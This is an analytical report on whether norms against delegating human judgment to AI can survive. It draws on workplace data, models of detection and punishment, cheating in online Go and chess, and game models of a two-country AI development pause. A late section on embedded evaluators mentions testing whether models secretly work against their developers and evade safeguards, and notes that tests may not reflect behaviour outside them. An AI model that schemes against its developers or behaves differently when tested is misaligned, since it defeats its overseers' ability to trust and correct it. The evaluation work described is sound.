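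The company's review records come closest to measuring delegated judgment. As AI use spread, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The company encouraged AI use, so these figures show what happens without a norm against delegation.

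Comments are an unreliable sign of careful review, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, or may copy a comment from an AI. He and colleagues also found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though that share is a crude measure of quality.

Public software projects show a similar but less certain pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with it. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

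### Hiding AI use and admitting it

Many employees say they hide their use of AI, but the share depends on the question asked. In a survey of over 1,000 US workers by the software company WalkMe, 48.8% admitted hiding their use at work to avoid judgment (Fortune, 2025). In a worldwide survey of 48,340 people by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees said they hid their use and presented AI-generated work as their own, according to Business Insider. In a UK survey of 2,000 employees covered by HRreview's *Most workers ‘hide their AI use as training gap widens’*, 81% of those who used AI weekly did not always disclose it, a figure that includes people who usually do.

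Other surveys suggest more openness. EMARKETER's *AI at work* cites a 2025 survey in which 32% of respondents kept their AI use secret from their employers. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, found that roughly three in four US knowledge workers were open with managers and colleagues about using AI.

All these figures are self-reported, and people who hide AI use from their employers may also hide it from a pollster. Most don't distinguish between permitted use and rule-breaking. A survey by the software company PagerDuty comes closer to measuring rule-breaking. TechRadar reports that 66% of the office professionals surveyed had used AI tools they thought their employers did not permit, though using a forbidden tool is different from letting it make a decision.

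Experiments help explain the secrecy. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how people react when someone discloses using AI, across various tasks and occupations. Disclosure reduced trust in all 13 experiments, which involved over 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The effect was smaller but still present among people who liked technology. However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that whether disclosure reduced trust depended on how it was made.

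Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further if someone else exposes the AI use. Whether to disclose it therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduces trust in an employee twice as much as disclosure does, staying silent is better as long as that chance is below one half. NeurIPS gave authors another reason to be honest. It rejected papers with a Pangram score of 50% or more if their authors had denied or failed to declare using AI, but it acted against other authors only at scores of 80% or more.

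### What people gain by delegating

The best measurements of the gain come from software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, they attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two other methods estimate the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a typical firm could expect.

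Developers who adopt AI coding tools increase their output of code more than their output of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Developers who adopted all the available kinds of AI tool saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. The number of new apps rose in most of the app stores they examined, but total use of new apps did not increase.

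They attribute this gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, meaning that more of one does little to replace the other. For a simple illustration, let A be the amount of code and H the amount of review, both starting at 1 and equally important. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

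If AI raises A to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%. But if the firm also doubles H by letting AI review code as well as people do, output reaches 2.27 times the original. Once AI writes the code, most of the remaining gain comes from delegating the judgment that the norm reserves for people.

None of these figures directly estimates g, which also depends on what firms would earn if all of them delegated, and the studies do not measure that. Suppose a firm earns 100 when everyone keeps to the norm and 130 when it alone delegates. If it would earn 90 when everyone delegates, restraint is worth 10 and g is 3. If it would earn 60, restraint is worth 40 and g is only 0.75. If it would earn more than 100, firms have no reason of their own to keep to the norm, even if the public loses influence. Demirer and colleagues warn that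 their results may not apply outside software, where AI use is most advanced.

### How many people could delegate

The number of players depends on whom the norm covers. A code-review norm at one company might apply to several hundred developers, while a norm for all office work would apply to many millions of people.

A growing share of US workers use AI regularly. *AI at Work, Quantified*, a summary of a Gallup poll, reports that 13% of US workers used AI daily and 28% a few times a week, up from 4% and 11% in 2023. In Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees, 67% of leaders whose employers provided AI tools used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 52% of managers and 46% of employees without a management role. The people with the most authority to make decisions were therefore the most frequent users. These figures are also self-reported, and they don't distinguish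 between having AI tidy up an email and letting it choose whom to hire.

The most important missing measurement is how often people let AI make decisions for them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* describes the evidence for actual delegation as uneven, and none of the studies of detectors, logs or workers measures it directly. Researchers could ask people to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and count how often they change it. But this would make people form their own judgment, which someone who delegates in everyday work may never do.

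## What the models predict for a norm against AI delegation

No study has tested the theory of repeated games on a norm against AI delegation, so the predictions below are inferences from results about cartels, communities and laboratory subjects. Most of these predictions follow from one invented example.

### When a check stops working

Suppose the markers of a national exam have agreed to grade every essay themselves instead of letting an AI system choose the marks. Each month, an examiner rechecks some of each marker's essays. The check flags 30% of markers who delegate and 5% of those who don't, so the likelihood ratio L is 6.

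Delegating gains a marker g and raises the chance of a fine F by 25 percentage points. The fine deters delegation if

0.25F ≥ g,

so it has to be at least 4g. Honest markers pay it in 5% of months, which costs each of them 0.2g a month on average.

If AI systems get better at imitating human marking, and the check flags only 8% of the markers who delegate, L falls to 1.6. The fine then has to rise to 33g, and false alarms cost each honest marker 1.67g a month, which is more than a marker could gain by delegating.

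If the fine is money that the other markers share, false alarms cost the group nothing on average, as with the payments between the lakeside towns. But a profession may have to punish people by suspending them or rejecting their work, and then nobody gains what an honest member loses. In the next table, markers are punished by suspension, during which they lose all the benefits of the agreement. The table uses a g of 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a monthly discount factor of 0.95.

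| Detection rate q | Likelihood ratio L | Fine needed F | Length of suspension | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 2.0 | 2.4 months | 0.90 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.3 | 4.6 months | 0.83 |
| 12% | 2.4 | 7.1 | 17 months | 0.64 |
| 10% | 2 | 10 | none is long enough | 0 |
| 8% | 1.6 | 16.7 | none is long enough | 0 |

The models therefore predict a sudden collapse. When the detection rate is just above 10.1%, the agreement still gives markers about half of its full value. Below that rate, even permanent expulsion is too mild to deter delegation, and everyone delegates. A warning sign would be suspensions that keep getting longer while honest markers still receive them in 5% of months. Counting violations would give no warning, because no marker gains by delegating until the detection rate falls below 10.1%.

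### Groups that can only punish everyone

Suppose the markers cannot suspend individuals and can respond to a flag only by dropping the agreement for a while, so that everyone delegates. The check on each marker is as accurate as before (30% against 5%), but a larger group has more false alarms.

| Markers | Chance of at least one flag if all comply | Likelihood ratio L | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
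| 2 | 10% | 3.4 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 34% | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 37% | 1.4 | 0 |

With nine or more markers, the agreement fails no matter how patient they are. They could wait for several flags before responding, but the patience they need would still rise very quickly with the number of markers, as it did for the towns.

If the markers can suspend only the person flagged, the average payoff is 0.90 whether there are five markers or 5,000. The work of checking grows with the group, but random audits can limit it.

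Norms against delegation should therefore survive better where someone can link a decision to a person and punish that person alone. A conference can do this with a peer reviewer, and an employer can do it with an engineer who approves code. A norm that citizens should think for themselves is much harder to enforce, because no one sees most of the decisions it covers and the public can't suspend a citizen for asking a chatbot how to vote. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would come from many small choices of this kind, for which the theory predicts the least restraint.

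### Expecting better AI

With the 30% check and a discount factor of 0.95, the markers can deter delegation as long as the gain from it, g, is no more than about 2.4. A much better AI system might save them so much work that g exceeds this limit. If they expect such a system, the agreement can fail before the system arrives.

| Chance per month that a system arrives that ends the agreement | Effective discount factor | Largest g that the markers can deter now |
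|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the agreement fails immediately, although g is still 0.5 and the check works as well as before. If everyone knows the date the system will arrive, the agreement unravels from that date back to the present. Reliable news that next year's models will fool the check would have the same effect.

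This prediction depends on g rising. If better AI made human judgment more valuable to the markers in the same proportion as it raised the gain from delegating, g would not change, and they could keep the agreement.

### Go players who looked at the answer

Online Go and chess players are already subject to a norm against AI delegation. They must choose each move themselves, although they can easily open a program that plays far better than they do.

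*We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026) quotes and discusses an account of AI use at an online Go school by Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who began teaching there in 2020. The school's league had no ratings or prizes, so the teachers didn't expect much cheating. Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually.

Most students later said they had been curious or lazy. They would get stuck on a move and glance at a second monitor, where an AI program was often already running. Others said they wanted to avoid looking incompetent in front of the school.

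The teachers had little trouble spotting this. In some games, both sides played the moves the program ranked highest from beginning to end. But the teachers only hinted at what they knew, calling such games "too good to review". Tournament organisers were also reluctant to act. In 2018, the referee of a European online team championship had a player banned on circumstantial evidence, but the player's team won an appeal. Vazquez Nuñez thinks the case made accusations risky and led people to expect that cheats would go unpunished.

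Warnings and fair-play committees did little to stop cheating in online tournaments. But in the most important online events of the pandemic, players had to sit in front of a camera, and Vazquez Nuñez reports that this ended almost all the cheating, even though a determined cheat could have got round it.

The formula for deterrence fits the school quite well. Detection was good, but the fine was close to zero, so even a tiny gain made cheating worthwhile. The effect of the cameras is harder to explain, because a player willing to evade them had little more to fear than before. Perhaps the gain was so small that evading a camera wasn't worth the trouble. People who delegate out of laziness may give up when delegating takes effort.

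The account also casts doubt on the models' shared assumption that players know when they are defecting. The students felt that they were still in control of their games and that the program only helped them express their own ideas. People checking a suspicious game tended to consult their own AI program, come to see its move as the natural one, and so underestimate how often others had cheated. If the people who enforce a norm also rely on AI, the detection rate can fall even though the evidence is as good as before.

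### Automatic bans in online chess

Chess.com, a large site for online chess, enforces its norm much more strictly. According to the company's own *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, its software analysed about 20 million games a day in the first three months of 2025. In that time, the site closed about 314,000 accounts for breaking its rules, which also forbid losing on purpose to meet weaker opponents. It closed about 85% of them without human review.

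The company describes its false alarms as a deliberate choice. A very strict standard of evidence would almost never punish an innocent player but would let tens of thousands of cheats continue, while a loose one would catch almost all the cheats and ban many honest players. Green and Porter's firms face the same choice when they set a trigger price. Players appealed about 28,000 of the closures, and the company upheld 0.2% of the appeals, or about 56. This does not establish the false-alarm rate, because the company judges the appeals itself and most banned players never appeal.

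The site closed the accounts of 0.48% of its active users in December 2025 and 0.52% in January 2026, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). The company believes that fewer than 1% of players cheat. But the closures include only the cheats it caught. If it caught one in three, for example, about 1.6% of users would have cheated in January.

Bans are a weak threat to players who have little to lose. *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month*, another page by the company, states that nearly 40% of the accounts it closes are no more than two weeks old. A player with a new account has no rating or history to protect and may be able to open another. In the models, an expelled player loses the value of future cooperation, but someone who can return under a new name does not.

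Since September 2025, Chess.com has also required all players in events with prize money to use monitoring software, usually with two cameras. In another *Fair Play Update*, its head of fair play, Dan Rozovsky (2026), credits the software with keeping these events clean. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it doesn't publish the figures needed to check it.

| Setting | Chance of detection | Punishment | Reported result |
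|---|---|---|---|
| Go school league | High | Hints from teachers | About half of students cheated at least once |
| Major online Go tournaments | Cameras, easy to evade | Threat of disqualification | Almost no cheating |
| Ordinary games on Chess.com | Software checks every player | Account closed | About 0.5% of users caught each month |
| Prize events on Chess.com | Software and two cameras | Removal and possible ban | Clean, according to the company |

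This pattern fits the prediction that a norm survives in a very large group if someone can check and punish individuals. Chess.com's millions of players don't have to punish each other, because the company does it.

It is only weak evidence, though. One school is enough to show that AI use may become common without any money at stake, even where it is easy to spot. But it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the cameras, since the tournaments that required them were also more prestigious, which may have made players behave better. Vazquez Nuñez's figures are one teacher's estimates, and there was no second school with strict bans for comparison.

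The chess and Go figures also measure different things. Half of the Go students cheated at some point over several years, while Chess.com reports the share of users it catches in one month. If it caught a different 0.5% of users every month, the total would reach 18% in three years. Neither case tests the predictions that the norm would collapse suddenly or that it would end early when people expect better AI.

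### A pause agreed by two countries

In theory, restraint is easier to sustain in small groups, because each member can watch the others separately. But a few governments or companies may also have much more to gain by defecting than an exam marker does. Several researchers have modelled an agreement among such actors to stop developing more capable AI. Such a pause would still allow people to delegate decisions to existing systems, but it could slow the rise in what they gain by delegating.

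*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified 36-month pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

Both countries keep installing computers during the pause, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover a breach and respond.

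The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances and gets away with it receives 3.2, while the other receives 0.6. On the bakers' scale, g is 0.47 and ℓ is 0.27. If monitors discover the breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both receive 1. Secretly advancing therefore doesn't pay if

(1 + g) × (1 − probability of discovery) ≤ 1.

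This requires the probability of future punishment to be at least g/(1 + g), or 32%. The same expression gave the lowest discount factor that could sustain restraint under perfect monitoring, where it measured how much the players had to care about the future.

When there is less time to discover a breach, the monitoring rate must be higher to keep this probability at 32%. The rate is the average number of discoveries per month that the monitors would make while a breach continued. Each country pays 27 times this rate and gains only 1.5 from the pause before paying for monitoring, so it will not accept a rate above 0.056.

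| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In month 24, monitoring could still deter a breach, but it would lower both countries' payoffs so much that they would rather race and receive 1. The countries can support the pause only until the follower's catch-up time reaches 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. This happens after 18.9 months, about half the pause's planned length.

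The date is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the countries can support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| A response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
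| The follower has as much computing capacity as the leader | never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause lasts until month 31.8, when the model stops applying. By then, the planned restart would come before the follower could catch up.

The result resembles the collapse of the exam markers' agreement, since cooperation ends when punishment can no longer deter violations without too great a loss. But Gan's model is a finite game between two countries, not a repeated one. It covers a single round of decisions at each review date, and the countries cannot renew or renegotiate the pause. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier. Gan also chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. Even when the conditions for a pause hold, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race.

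The model assumes that all discoveries are true and public. If there were a 10% chance that a false report restarted the race even though both countries had complied, each would lose 10% of its expected gain from the pause. With the same payoffs, the monitors would also need about a 39% chance of discovering a real breach, instead of 32%, because a country that complies may end up in a race anyway.

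The model also assumes that overtaking the leader for a while is valuable in itself. In its main scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to develop AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only being first to develop such AI mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

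### How good verification has to be

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks. People who want the United States to win the race believe that the winner would dominate every rival. Katzke and Futerman reply that if this is true, racing is also extremely dangerous. A rival might attack to stop the project, the winner might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and the few people in charge of it could overturn their own country's democracy.

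If governments understand these dangers, each prefers mutual restraint to winning the race. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0, if we read the payoffs in the order the argument requires. A government would then hold back if it saw at least an 11% chance that the other would too. On the bakers' scale, g is −0.89, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has nothing to gain by defecting. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

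Gan's model does not require perfect verification either, since a 32% chance of discovery is enough. The two papers disagree about what a government would do if it were certain that its rival had stopped. In Gan's model, the government would secretly continue unless the threat of discovery deterred it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, it would stop too, so verification serves mainly to reassure it that its rival has stopped.

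Whether a government holds back depends on how it compares the danger of going ahead with the danger that a rival will. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. In that case, the United States would go ahead. To work, an agreement has to substantially lower the 20% estimate, which requires at least some evidence of what China is doing.

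Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in checks, derive a condition that covers both views. Let W be the value of winning a race relative to continued cooperation, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P the chance that the first country to defect wins. If losing is worth nothing, an agreement is stable when

W × (1 − D) × P < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating (W = 1.5) and the chance of catastrophe (D) is 10%, the agreement holds as long as P is below 74%. If W is 2 and D is unchanged, P has to be below 56%. Quick detection keeps P close to 50%, because the other country can respond before it has fallen far behind. If D is above 50%, the agreement is stable even at W = 2, however late detection comes, as Katzke and Futerman would expect.

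Aarne and Petrie also warn that an agreement based only on verification could unravel suddenly. Countries would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could put to forbidden uses as soon as the agreement failed.

Inspectors who can tell whether a country is complying may also learn its military secrets, another drawback of verification that Gan's figures leave out. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this the main reason that arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be smaller for superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that a country could keep separate from its military systems.

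### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to let outsiders check them, although not to verify a pause. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

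Both companies have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company they assess. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says these evaluators would have about as much access as an employee, so they could watch training and talk to staff. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, already a business partner, as its first embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

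The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about publication. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. OpenAI said it would remove confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

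On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

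Embedded evaluators provide a separate signal about each company, which in the theory makes targeted punishment possible. They could raise the detection rate considerably. But deterrence also needs a punishment, and the reported terms cover access and publication, but not what would follow a bad finding. Competitors that are holding back because they expect others to do the same would also need to see the result. If a company can remove the decisive evidence from a report, its competitors may know little more than before.

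The accuracy of the signal is uncertain too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that test results are informative about a model's behaviour outside the test. Nobody can therefore calculate a likelihood ratio for these evaluations the way one can for a detector of AI-written text.

### People who comply when no one is watching

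All these predictions assume that people hold back only because of what others will do to them, but many people keep to rules even when nobody is checking. In the laboratory, pairs cooperated to some extent even when no equilibrium supported cooperation.

Differences between people would make the collapse more gradual. Suppose 40% of the exam markers would never delegate, the temptation g of the rest is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an employer imposes a fixed fine of 2. When the check catches 30% of those who delegate, the fine deters anyone with g below 0.5, so 70% of all markers comply. When the check catches only 8%, the fine deters only those with g below 0.06, and 44% of all markers still comply. The collapse in the first example was sudden partly because all markers were treated as identical, and partly because the punishment was suspension, a threat that weakens as the agreement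 loses value.

However, some people comply only while they believe others do. In a confession published by Chess.com, a titled chess player wrote, "I was sure others were using it too". If many people think this way, honest markers may start to delegate once they suspect their colleagues of doing so, and a gradual decline in compliance could speed up.

### Norms that change what people want

A norm can also reduce the temptation to delegate, because a marker who feels ashamed of delegating gains less by it. If shame lowers the gain by 0.4, g falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The weak check, with an L of 1.6, could not sustain the agreement in the first example, but it would now support an average payoff of 0.83, and a discount factor of 0.80 would be enough. Teaching people to take pride in their own judgment might therefore help sustain the agreement as much as a better detector would.

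The Go school shows two limits to this. Students who believed they were still making their own decisions had little reason to feel ashamed. In the tournament case, the strong stigma against cheating made it harder to punish anyone, because the accusation seemed too serious for the evidence. People who value a norm highly may insist on more proof before they enforce it.

Habit could also increase the temptation to delegate. Collins quotes Vazquez Nuñez's observation that people underestimate how lost they will be once the AI's answer is no longer in front of them. A marker who had delegated for years might find grading much harder than before, which would raise g. If so, restoring a collapsed norm would require better detection than maintaining it would have. The models in this report do not include this effect because they hold the players' abilities constant.

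### When the end of restraint is good for others

In these models, the payoff of 1 counts only the players' benefit from restraint. When a cartel collapses, its members lose but their customers gain. The collapse of a norm against delegation could have the same effect. Suppose ten accounting firms agree that people must check every tax return, and each firm would lose 1 if the agreement ended. If AI checked the returns equally well and clients saved 15 in total, ending the agreement would leave society better off by 5.

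The accounting firms might also be better off without the norm while everyone else was worse off, if each firm's choice to delegate reduced the public's influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The firms' own interests would not then sustain the norm, so outsiders who wanted it to survive would have to pay the firms to keep it or penalise them for breaking it. The theory of repeated games can help to predict whether the firms will keep such a norm, but it cannot determine whether they should keep it.

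### How much the theory can predict

The folk theorem is another reason for caution, because it does not predict which equilibrium will occur. If players are patient and detection is good, a norm against delegation can be an equilibrium, but so can general delegation or an arrangement in which senior staff delegate and junior staff don't.

The models are more informative about when restraint should fail, but the conditions they give depend on the discount factor, the accuracy of detection and g. Nobody has measured all of these for a real norm against delegation, so an analyst who sees a norm survive can always suppose that g was small.

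Researchers could avoid this problem by estimating the three quantities before they look at the outcome. The evidence would count against the predictions if a large group kept to such a norm for years even though members had much to gain from delegating, nobody could check individuals, and few members felt bound by conscience. It would also count against them if norms with reliable individual checks and firm penalties failed as often as norms without them.
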